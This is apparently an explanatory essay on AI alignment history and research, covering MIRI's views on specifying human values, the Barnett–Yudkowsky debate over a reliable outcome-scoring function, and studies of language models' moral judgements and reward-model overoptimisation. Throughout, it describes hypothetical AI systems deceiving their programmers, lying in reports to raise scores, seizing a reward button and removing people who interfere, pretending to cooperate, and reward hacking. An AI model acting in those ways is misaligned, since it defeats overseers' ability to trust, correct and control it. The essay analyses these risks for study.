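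But the MIRI transcript, from seven years before GPT-4's release, also contains a passage that reads almost like an advance reply to Barnett. In Yudkowsky's fable about an AI that wants smiles, the AI gradually becomes clever enough to model its programmers. It realises that they wouldn't like its plan to alter people's brains and would change its goals if they found out, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring. The programmers may then be delighted because the AI "seems to be getting lots of new moral problems right", though they can learn nothing about its goals from its answers.

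The fable shows that MIRI didn't regard correct answers as proof of alignment, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected correct answers to be easy to get from a weaker machine with no plan to deceive anyone. The AI in the fable learns what people want as it becomes dangerous, and Yudkowsky said that strategic behaviour of this kind was far beyond the AIs of 2016.

### "Why not just tell it?"

In his 2017 talk, Soares discussed giving an AI instructions in plain language. He said many people ask why you can't just tell an AI to follow some moral rule, as Isaac Asimov's fictional robots do. One of Asimov's rules forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction. A robot that took this literally would have to interfere constantly to prevent the smallest risk of the slightest harm. If you want it to follow the rule loosely, it would need human intuitions about when the rule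 applies, and nobody has put those into the code. Soares thought safety-critical software needed precise goals of limited scope, at least to begin with.

Language models have changed this a great deal. If you tell one to look after your grandmother and keep her from harm, it won't conclude that it should lock her in the house. It has learned the intuitions Soares said were missing, or something close enough for ordinary use, without anyone turning them into precise rules.

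The transcript from MIRI also considers the obvious reply that a sufficiently clever machine would understand vague instructions. Soares said that this reply was "eliding the distinction" between a system's objective function and its model of the world. He gave three reasons why "do what I mean" wouldn't solve the problem:

- Nobody knew how to write the idea precisely in code.
- A machine might do what you mean only while that served some other goal, and stop when it found a better way to reach that goal.
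- A machine trained to do what you mean might learn something that matched in training and came apart from it in unfamiliar situations.

Language models largely get around the first problem, since developers can train for helpful behaviour without defining it. They don't remove the other two, which concern what the machine is actually trying to do. The list therefore supports both sides. Soares did count the lack of a precise specification as an obstacle, but he thought that having one would still leave the other two problems unsolved.

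Elsewhere in the MIRI transcript, Soares said it was "hard to transmit our values to AI systems". Barnett took this at face value, but the surrounding discussion makes it less decisive. In a note, Soares compares values to cats, as he had in 2015, and says that a learning system might plausibly pick up the relevant concept. He says most of the critical work is in designing a good process for learning values and ensuring that the part of the system that searches for actions is "correctly hooked up" to the result. The better the learning process, the less precisely people would have to state their values.

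He then ranked the problems more clearly than any of the earlier texts had. He thought the most important part of alignment was being able to look inside a system and confirm that it was actually pursuing the targets its designers had trained it towards. He added that thinking up plausible goals doesn't help if nobody can direct the system's work at a given goal. So there is good evidence that, by 2017, at least one leading figure at MIRI considered specification hard but not the hardest part of alignment.

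### After 2017

The emphasis on motivation is stronger still in a conversation between the blogger Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky, which followed a series of MIRI discussions in late 2021. Alexander asked why an AI punished for stealing would learn "don't get caught" when most children come to think that stealing is wrong. Yudkowsky answered that evolution gave children inherited parts out of which an upbringing can build a conscience, much as some animals have genes for growing a thicker coat in cold weather. Putting a different species out in the snow won't make it grow one. He estimated that the inherited instructions for wiring a human brain come to about 7.5 megabytes, and said that training a huge neural network by gradient descent would produce nothing like a human who had those instructions and a childhood. Alexander and Yudkowsky never discuss whether the AI would know what stealing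 is.

Yudkowsky still considered the complexity of human values a problem in 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that what people really value is too complicated to teach a powerful AI correctly on the first try. He also thought that the main alternative, an AI that accepts correction, goes against the way capable agents reason, and that nobody knew how to use training to point a system's goals at particular things in the world. He was willing to accept an AI with far from perfect values if it could do something very useful without killing almost everyone. That makes an exact description of human values less central, but he still treated teaching them as a separate hard problem.

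### The note of May 2024

In the note he added to his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky denied that MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand human values, and the texts support his denial. He wrote that the story of the burning building isn't about an AI "literally at all", and that he would have used an AI in the example if he had wanted to show what AIs can't do. He described the complexity of human values as a narrow point within a larger argument.

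Barnett couldn't tell whether the note was aimed at him. He disputed the larger argument rather than the parable itself. In that argument, many readers had taken the parable to show how hard it is to separate good outcomes from bad ones.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected to the claim that the essay had nothing to do with AI. The Outcome Pump has no mind, but the essay calls it a genie and later discusses more intelligent genies, and the powerful genies Yudkowsky expected to meet in reality were AIs. Someone defending the note replied that the essay is relevant to AI because it describes how complicated a task is, and that a mindless device is a good way to show this because it leaves the machine's abilities aside. Despite their disagreement, both accept that the story is meant to teach something about AI.

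The essay supports the defender on its main point. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so its failure can't show that a machine would misunderstand them. Near the end, Yudkowsky says that a safe genie must share the values that led you to make the wish, which is about what the genie wants. But readers had good reason from the start to apply the story to AI. In the original discussion beneath it, he warned that a powerful enough Outcome Pump could wish even more powerful ones into existence, until people could no longer control them by trial and error. In his 2012 version, Muehlhauser told beginners to imagine an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump, and he replaced "genie" with "[AI]" when he quoted the essay's sentence about the only safe genie.

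The commenters also disagreed about the role of complexity in the larger argument. One suggested that it showed why an AI wouldn't end up with human values by luck. Another replied that luck would fail for simple values too. If it takes *N* yes-or-no choices to pick out a goal, and nothing steers the process, the chance of getting the right goal is 1 in 2^*N*. For 20 choices that is about one in a million, and even a goal as simple as making diamonds would probably need more than 20. So complexity makes little practical difference if nobody can steer an AI's goals at all. It matters if people have enough control to give an AI a simple goal but not a complicated one.

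That reading of the 2007 essay is helpful, but the note oversimplifies the history. It describes the essay's literal claim fairly and correctly denies that MIRI had made a certain prediction about superintelligence. It doesn't address Barnett's question of whether MIRI expected it to be hard to get a usable account of human values from weaker machines.

### What MIRI's researchers most likely believed

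MIRI's writings show that it thought specifying human values was hard. Yudkowsky called communication the real problem in 2008, Arbital attributed the difficulty to the work of specifying niceness, and the 2016 agenda listed objective functions as one of two main obstacles.

A more plausible reading is that MIRI thought specifying values was hard but secondary. This fits Soares's 2017 talk well, and the later conversation with Alexander even better. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky's position in 2008, when he presented the focus on an AI's contrary desires as a beginner's mistake. MIRI's emphasis changed over the years, and people who joined the discussion late may have assumed that it had always held the later view.

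The record as a whole best supports the view that MIRI expected human values to be hard to specify while machines were still safe to ask about them. This explains how Bensinger could write in one essay both that a superintelligence would know exactly what you meant and that picking out good values was terribly difficult. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking AI likewise learns what its programmers want only as it becomes able to deceive them. In both cases, the machine gains the knowledge when people can no longer rely on it to share that knowledge honestly, so they would have to work out the values themselves beforehand. GPT-4 does not fit this sequence, because it could discuss right and wrong sensibly while its makers could still switch it off.

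This helps Barnett, but it supports a weaker claim than his first premise. Nobody in these texts says it would be hard to build a program that judges described outcomes about as well as an average person, without acting itself. The writers mostly wanted values specified precisely enough for a superintelligence to pursue, and Bensinger wanted an "excellent" ethicist. Someone who was at MIRI in 2013 could therefore be surprised by GPT-4's moral common sense and still think most of what they had meant by specification remained to be done.

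## Would a reliable scoring function for outcomes make alignment easier?

A machine that judges outcomes well might make the rest of the alignment problem easier. Barnett and Yudkowsky argued about this in October 2024, in the comments on the 2007 essay. Both imagined a machine that judges outcomes much better than GPT-4 does. Barnett imagined a function that takes any state of the world and returns a number for how good it is, and that people can inspect, run and rely on. Yudkowsky imagined a black box that evaluates outcomes perfectly.

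### A short name for a complicated thing

Barnett took Yudkowsky's larger argument to be that human values are complicated, so it is hard to get an AI to care about them. He thought a reliable scoring function would avoid this problem. The AI wouldn't need to contain everything people value. It would only have to care about getting a high score from the function, and that goal is short to describe even if the function contains billions of numbers. In the same way, a wedding guest who doesn't know the couple's taste can still buy something from their gift list.

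Arbital's *Complexity of value* says there is no "simple and non-meta solution" to the question of what an AI should prefer. In the discussion beneath it, the author explained that "meta" covers anything with a level of indirection, such as an AI that asks people about ambiguous cases or one that models what they mean. The thesis concerns an AI that must be complete when built, with no further information from humans. Barnett's pointer is indirect, so it doesn't refute the thesis. But complicated values are then an obstacle only if indirect methods also fail.

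A reply in the same discussion comes close to Barnett's view. It is about a limited AI that people ask to do simple-seeming things, such as painting all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars. According to the reply, having simple and robust ways to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones in such cases would avert edge instantiation and "all the other value identification problems". That is a large concession about identifying values, though it doesn't cover getting the AI to act on them.

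### The button

Yudkowsky answered that "One cannot hook up a function to an AI directly", because the function has to exist physically somewhere, for example as a person pressing a button. An AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to take over the button. From the AI's point of view this isn't cheating, because it has learned what the button responds to.

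The Regret Button in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay failed in a similar way. The owner's judgement was fine, but it had no effect because the owner died before pressing the button.

Nobody can drug a language model on a server, but its score still depends on the description it receives. Suppose that engineers train a rescue robot, and that a perfect function scores the robot's own report of what happened. A good outcome scores 1 and a bad one 0. A real rescue works 90% of the time, and a false report that the mother is safe gets past the engineers 99% of the time. If the robot pursues the score it receives, the two plans are worth

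real rescue: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

false report: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

and it lies. If it pursues the score that the real outcome deserves, the rescue is still worth 0.9 and the lie is worth 0, because the mother is still in the fire. The function makes no mistake in either case, since it correctly judges whatever outcome it is told about. Improving the function therefore wouldn't stop the robot from lying.

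Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that there is no known function of webcam images that gives a high score only when the people outside the webcam's view are safe. He regarded this as a fact about the world that a cleverer or better-behaved program wouldn't change.

The strength of the objection depends on where engineers put the function. The broom's program scores *predicted* outcomes before it acts. If Barnett's function were the objective in that program, it would give a terrible score to the predicted world in which the broom had drugged its operator. The broom would have no reason to tamper with anything, because the program would score tampering in advance like any other plan.

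This design has a different problem, which is that someone has to turn the program's predictions into descriptions that the function can judge, and those descriptions must include the drugged operator. This is much the same difficulty as finding the diamonds in AIXI's hypotheses. Language models also have no line of code that specifies a goal, so their developers mostly use scores to train them, and Yudkowsky's objection applies in full to that use.

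### An AI that wants the button pressed

Yudkowsky's other, more basic objection was that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal. He allowed that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches to alignment, but he thought this problem would still make them too hard.

*AGI Ruin* argues that training on exactly the right scores can still produce a system with a different goal, as natural selection for reproductive success produced people with other goals. It adds that engineers can reward outward behaviour but have no general way to give a system a particular inner property or check that it is there.

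Byrnes thinks engineers could give an AI one kind of goal. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), he describes how to make the brain-like AI he has in mind want somebody to press a button on a wall. After letting the AI learn about the world and switching off any competing drives, engineers would give it a video feed of the button and press the button a few times, with a reward each time. The press is conspicuous and the reward always follows at once, so the learning algorithm easily connects the two. He compares the process to getting an animal addicted to a drug.

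Such an AI could do a lot of work. Byrnes imagines giving it a bank account with $100,000 and promising to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion. He would wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, so that lawyers and accountants could look for crimes. This might go well until the AI could seize the button. It would then want to do so, and probably to get rid of anyone who might interfere. Byrnes calls the plan terrible and says people will be tempted to try it anyway.

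If Byrnes is right, "point at anything" is too strong, but the exception isn't reassuring because he expects abstract targets, such as a desire to be helpful, to be much harder. With those, no conspicuous event comes just before the reward. The target in Barnett's function could be a number on a screen, which is as easy to notice as a button press, or it could be the score that the real outcome deserves. That score is abstract, and there may be nothing to see when the AI earns it.

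A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that even the button would remain the agent's target. The commenter thought a very dumb agent would be happy with videos of somebody pressing the button, a smarter one would want a real press, and a still smarter one would notice the wire behind the button and want to control its own reward circuit. The commenter didn't know whether anyone could stop the agent at the right level of "realness".

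An AI trained with rewards won't necessarily want the rewards themselves. Byrnes describes a variation in which people pause the AI after it sends an email, score the email out of its sight, and deliver the reward as it resumes. Sending a good email might then feel satisfying in itself, like swallowing food when you're hungry. He still expects that AI to try to get a copy of itself onto the internet and gather power, but its goal wouldn't be to get a reward button pressed.

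### Checking the work

Barnett thought Yudkowsky was assuming that an AI would hack or deceive its supervisors. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control nearly all the time. He mentioned iterated amplification and distillation, a method associated with Christiano in which a person works with copies of an AI to produce better judgements than either could alone, and developers train the next AI on those judgements. His reasons were that checking an answer tends to be easier than producing it, and that people can evaluate and monitor a system with tools that have no goals of their own. He guessed that if Yudkowsky had made specific predictions about this, they would have done worse than Christiano's.

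Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. You can check a finished sudoku in a minute, and a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. But a supervisor usually has to approve a plan before there is an outcome to score. Suppose the plan for the burning building includes opening a valve in the basement. The function can give an explosion a terrible score, but somebody has to know that the valve is connected to the gas main.

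Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that judging an AI's plans gets harder as AIs improve. If you could foresee everything an AI's plan would do, he writes, the AI would be much weaker than people in that area. This seems too strong as a general rule, since you can see that a chess program has won without predicting its moves. The argument is more convincing for plans whose damage comes late or is hard to see. Byrnes gives the example of asking an AI how to align more powerful AIs. Yudkowsky and Christiano already disagree about what would work, so an AI might earn its reward with a plan that is persuasive but wrong.

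AI researchers have also suggested combining human scores with measurements from the world. Under one proposal, users would report how satisfied they were and the system would adjust its rewards to match. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that this won't work. He starts from two familiar failures. A system can find unintended ways to score well, or it can learn a goal that matches its rewards only in training.

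An older scheme shows more exactly where a scoring function would help. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered paying an AI in secret strings of numbers that it can't forge, which people would destroy if it tried to steal them. The first string gives the AI 99% of all the value it could ever get, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that rebelling carries a 2% risk of losing the next string and cooperating carries a 1% risk. Rebellion then costs the AI

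0.99 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.0099

of the total. All the later strings together are worth only 0.01, and an AI that cooperates can already expect to get about 99% of that. So rebellion could gain it at most about 0.0001, and the AI does better by cooperating.

For this to work, the AI has to value the strings, trust people to hand them over, and believe that rebelling is too risky. People also have to be able to tell whether its work is in their interest, which Bostrom warned was a large assumption. Barnett's function would help only with that last condition. An AI that understood the function's scores might be better able to predict when people would hand over the strings, but it would still have to trust them to do it.

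One participant in the 2024 discussion asked what a language model adds, since a program could simply ask a person to rate each outcome. The participant argued that a person is just as "direct" a function as a file of numbers, and that hundreds of gigabytes of numbers are hardly transparent. They accepted that a model is faster and cheaper and can repeat its answers exactly, but didn't think this mattered much unless the ratings were good. Barnett's function is assumed to give good ratings, so these advantages do matter. At 200 outcomes a day, a careful person would need 50,000 days to judge 10 million. A reliable program could make engineers' training signals much better, even though a person could judge any outcome that it could.

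### Two arguments from complexity

Barnett and Yudkowsky both accept that nobody can write human values down by hand, and that they therefore have no short description. Another commenter thought people were basing two different arguments on this.

The first argument is that an AI probably won't end up with human values by luck. Some process will determine an AI's goals, and people don't know how to steer that process towards any particular goal. If they don't steer it, it is less likely to produce a complicated goal than a simple one, and human values are complicated.

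The second is that the more complicated human values are, the harder it is to point at them, and the more work it takes to make an AI pursue them. Barnett disputes this because he thinks people can point at something complicated with a short reference, as the wedding guest does.

GPT-4's skill at judging outcomes is relevant only to the argument about effort. It may give people a short way to indicate which outcomes they want, but it doesn't give them a way to steer the process that determines an AI's goals. The commenter thought Barnett had answered the argument about effort when the argument under discussion was about luck.

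Someone else objected to the argument about luck, because luck would fail for simple values too.

### A thousand bits and fifty

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to write out human values in full and only 50 to write "do what this function scores highly". These are invented numbers. Suppose also that designers can fix *k* of the necessary bits and that the rest come out at random. If the goal has *N* bits, the chance of getting all of it right is

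P = 2^−(N − k).

| Bits the designers can fix | Pointer (50 bits) | Values in full (1,000 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^301 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 10^298 |
| 45 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 3 × 10^287 |
| 50 | certain | 1 in 10^286 |
| 1,000 | certain | certain |

If designers have no control, the chance of getting the pointer right is 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion, and the chance of getting the full list right is 2^−1000, so nobody should rely on either. With complete control, designers could write in all 1,000 bits and wouldn't need the pointer. The pointer makes a practical difference only when they can fix roughly 45 bits or more but far fewer than 1,000.

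If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can point an AI at anything, both sides have a problem. Barnett's function would barely improve the odds of alignment, but the complexity of human values wouldn't be what makes alignment hard either, because an attempt to make a diamond maximizer would fail as well. Complexity would still be a reason to doubt that an AI will turn out kind by chance. If complexity does add much to the work of alignment, as Arbital claimed, designers must have some control over an AI's goals, and in that case a short pointer to human values could be extremely valuable.

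Researchers also have to control the right bits. One participant suggested that they might be able to make an AI more ambitious but not steer it in any other way. A good AI would perhaps be ambitious too, so this might raise the chance of getting a good one by half a bit, or a factor of about 1.4. That is too little to matter when the chance is one in a quadrillion.

The calculation also counts a goal with one wrong bit as a complete failure. This is close to Arbital's view of fragility, in which an AI that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might create none of the value. If some nearly right goals can be good enough, as Carlsmith thinks, all the chances in the table are too low. But accepting nearly right goals wouldn't help with an AI whose goal came out almost entirely at random.

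### How long is the pointer?

Fifty bits might be about right for a programmer who already has the function saved as a file and types its name, but it may be far too low for the process that gives an AI its goals. The commenter who separated the two arguments explained this with a story about Alice, who wants to grow meat in vats.

Alice needs cow cells with about 500 particular gene variants. Reading a genome is very expensive in her world, so she can only grow whole batches and see how they turn out. When she selects for cells that make better meat, she also gets cells that grow like cancers. Bob then tells her about a formula that scores any genome for how well its cells will make meat. He says her target is now simple, because she can point to the formula. Alice agrees that someone choosing random lines of Python code would now find the target much sooner. But her cells don't get their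 genes from random lines of Python, and she still can't put the 500 variants into them.

Another participant replied that the story fits 2007, when nobody knew how to direct a machine's behavior using what it had learned, and that researchers now have several plausible plans for doing so. The storyteller called this off topic because Barnett had argued only that the target was now simple. But the reply bears on the pointer's length. If a network already represents what people want, training may need only a small change to connect that representation to the network's choices, as Turner expected with diamonds. The pointer would then be short for the training process as well as for a programmer.

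Pointers to other goals would also be short. The network may represent what people want, what they would approve of, what a rater would say and what score it will receive. Picking one of the four takes only two bits, but the training examples have to supply them. If all four goals lead to the same action in every example, the examples supply neither bit. A similar worry appears on Arbital about the full 1,000 bytes, because labelled examples may not include the cases that would settle the last 50 bytes. A short pointer leaves much less to settle, but supervisors are most likely to be fooled in the cases where approval and real benefit differ.

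### Where the two sides agree

Late in the discussion, the participant who had objected to the argument about luck wrote that machines seem to have no trouble computing very complicated functions, including descriptions of human values that would have seemed like magic in 2007. The participant thought the main difficulty, "if there is one", was getting such a function to serve as the AI's values. The commenter who had told the meat story replied, "Right, that is the problem", and didn't know of anyone in the discussion who disagreed.

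Barnett could accept this, since he had said he was making a narrow point about specifying what you want. He and Yudkowsky differ mainly on how hard the remaining step will be. Barnett expects people to supervise AIs closely enough to give them accurate rewards throughout training. Yudkowsky expects that to fail once an AI can fool or overpower whoever gives the rewards.

Turner thinks both of them expect too much of a scoring function. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), he argues that it doesn't need to be safe for a smart agent to maximise, and that building one that is might be harder than alignment itself. He sees rewards as a tool for shaping how an AI thinks. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal. On this view, Barnett's function would be useful for deciding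 when to give rewards, and it wouldn't have to be perfect. The hard part would be knowing which rewards produce which values, and Turner agrees that training might instil the wrong ones.

Another participant doubted that human values would be the main obstacle, even if complexity does matter. Suppose that training starts to produce AIs that only pretend to cooperate once the behaviour it has to search for is complicated enough. The danger then depends on the most complicated thing people ask for, and ordinary decency may well be simpler than inventing molecular machines. An AI that was pretending would also rescue your mother exactly as you wished, without blowing up the building, while you had power over it.

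## How good are language models' value judgements, and do they hold up when optimised against?

Barnett and Yudkowsky were arguing about an imaginary function that judges outcomes reliably. Language models are the closest thing anyone has to it. Researchers can test a model's verdicts by comparing them with people's on everyday cases. They can also use the verdicts as a score for training another model and see what that model learns to do to score highly. A model can do well on the first test and still fail badly on the second.

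### Everyday cases

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well GPT-4.5 could predict people's judgements of everyday behaviour, for which the rules are mostly unwritten. They combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting or doing a jigsaw puzzle, with 15 settings, such as a church or a family dinner, to make 555 situations. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per situation. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each situation.

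Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were off by 0.68 points on average. None of the 555 people came as close to the averages with their own ratings. Three other models did nearly as well:

| Model | Average error | People it beat | People it beat using whole numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
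| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while people gave their own opinions. Suppose half the population rates kissing at the cinema 7 and the other half rates it 2. The average is 4.5, so everybody is off by 2.5, and a model that answers 4.5 gets a perfect score even though nobody gave that rating. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared standard. That is plausible for crying on a bus, but less so for moral questions on which people sincerely disagree.

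A model can also predict the average opinion accurately and still judge badly. One that accurately predicted white opinion in Virginia in 1850 would have rated slavery acceptable. Barnett asked only for a function about as good as an average person, so this is a smaller problem for him than for someone who wants a machine to improve on current morality.

Language models did less well in a study of explicitly moral cases. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), researchers compared predictions from GPT-4o and an older model with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

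A correlation mostly shows whether a model puts cases in the right order. The right order is enough for choosing between two certain outcomes, but a program that maximises expected value also needs the right distances between ratings. Suppose people rate a safe plan 6, and a risky plan has an 80% chance of an outcome they rate 8 and a 20% chance of one they rate 1. The risky plan has an expected value of 6.6, so it is the better choice. If a model exaggerates in the way the study found and rates the same three outcomes 8, 9 and 0, their order is unchanged, but the risky plan's expected value is now 7.2, so the program would choose the safe plan.

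*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times advice column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and that the two sources did not differ significantly in perceived nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with some scepticism.

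One reason for caution is that these ratings measure how the advice comes across. Developers train chatbots to produce answers that raters like, so a test that asks raters which answer they like favours chatbots. An earlier study drew a similar objection. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without telling them which were which. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, argues that people thought the model's reasoning was better because of its writing style. Dillion's study is still good evidence that GPT-4o gives advice most people find sensible.

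### Where the judgements go wrong

A scoring function should give an outcome the same score however the question is worded. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that the way earlier studies presented the options had distorted the results, and that those studies' conclusions about models' moral judgements do not hold.

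In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found two further consistent errors when they asked models to decide or advise on realistic moral dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compares the models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall result, the models usually preferred doing nothing, and more strongly than the people did.

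A second experiment, with 490 people, found the same bias towards inaction. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whichever action that implied. Such a model could give a doctor contradictory advice, answering "no" both when asked whether to continue a painful treatment and when asked whether to stop it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more natural dilemmas, where the human participants did not show them.

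You can detect the "no" bias by asking the question both ways round. The preference for inaction is harder to correct, because some of it may be morally right. Many people think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and a judge biased against drastic action would help to rule out the "crazy and irreversible" acts that worried Barnett. But a strong preference for inaction would be a poor guide for the Outcome Pump's owner, whose mother dies if nobody acts. The preference also means that the model is scoring how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself.

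A model's judgement sometimes depends on who is involved. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models and found biases in dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as sex or race.

Judgements of the same act also vary between societies. In one survey, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with these ratings and found that they make societies look more alike than they are and get some of the differences wrong. GPT-4.5's excellent results with Americans therefore don't carry over to everyone. Barnett's "average person" also has to come from a particular society, since an average American and an average Indonesian may judge the same behaviour at a dinner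 party differently.

Using several models as judges would help less than you might expect, because they make similar mistakes. GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models pictured someone absorbed in a book during the service, while people thought of hymns and scripture. All four models in the study were also too harsh on mumbling at the cinema, where it may be the politest way to talk.

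The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. If the errors are of equal size, averaging the judgements of four such models reduces the typical error by about 21%, compared with 50% if their errors were unrelated. Even averaging an unlimited number of models whose errors correlate at 0.49 would reduce it by only 30%.

### What a search does to a good score

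Reading in church is common, and people can easily spot the models' mistake about it, but a system that searches for high scores will also find cases that nobody thought to test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when such a search targets a reward model, the network that stands in for human raters during training. Overoptimisation means pushing the reward model's score so far that real quality suffers. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

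Human ratings of every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n*, where you generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. Some of the winner's score will be luck. Suppose the score is true quality plus an unrelated random error, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above average will then be only one point better on average. This effect makes the score overstate the winner's quality, but it can't make true quality fall, since a higher score still means a better answer on average.

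True quality did fall, though, and Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the score becomes less accurate on unusual answers. If longer answers were usually better in the training examples, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a hard search for high-scoring answers will then find ones that are far too long. A powerful broom would exploit an error in its objective in the same way.

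To put amounts of optimisation on one scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the optimised system answers exactly as the starting model did, and it grows as the system favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. For best-of-*n* it is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

where log is the natural logarithm. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, true quality follows

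R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*).

Quality is measured from the starting model's average. The number *a* describes how fast quality improves at first, and *b* how fast the errors in the score take over. The slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so quality peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to its starting level at *d* = *a*/*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the peak is at 5 and the gain is gone at 10:

| Answers sampled (*n*) | *d* | True quality |
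|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 |
| 7 × 10^43 | 10 | 0 |

These values of *a* and *b* are only for illustration. Nobody can sample 200 billion answers to a question, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000. They chose the formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results from 1,000 to 60,000. With a less accurate score, the peak comes much sooner. If *b* is 0.2, quality peaks at about 1,400 answers with a gain of 1.25, and the gain falls to zero at *d* = 5.

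Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. In the formula, a smaller *b* makes quality peak later and at a higher level, but quality still falls eventually unless *b* is zero.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* can, because each step builds on the one before. Gao and colleagues found that true quality also rises and then falls under reinforcement learning, following *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

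If developers divide the training into *k* stages and collect new ratings for a new reward model at each stage, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of *bd* log *k*, or about 0.7 with *b* = 0.1, *d* = 5 and four stages. The prediction assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same across stages, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

More ratings also help, but surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

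√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the score and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Optimising beyond about log *M* brings no further gain and risks making things worse. They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the curve fitted very well. At 300,000 comparisons the square root of log *M* is 3.55, and doubling the data only raises it to 3.65. Doubling the square root itself would take about 8 × 10^21 comparisons.

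Their theory treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to the quality of every other answer, which makes learning harder than it really is. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about safe objectives has the same limitation. The slow growth still appeared in the experiments, which used real networks that do learn general patterns. But a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the data support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula.

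### Language models as judges in training

Gao's reward models were small, and they returned a number without explanation. Developers now often use a language model as the judge, which is much closer to what Barnett had in mind. For each question they write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should include or avoid. The judge marks each item, and the score is the weighted share of items the answer satisfies.

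*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

A language model that scores answers might be biased towards answers that are long, flatter the user or contain self-praise. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer's score does no harm, because it doesn't change which answer scores highest. A bias is dangerous when the model being trained can get more from it by changing how it writes. Reward hacking happens when training raises the score through the bias instead of by improving the answers.

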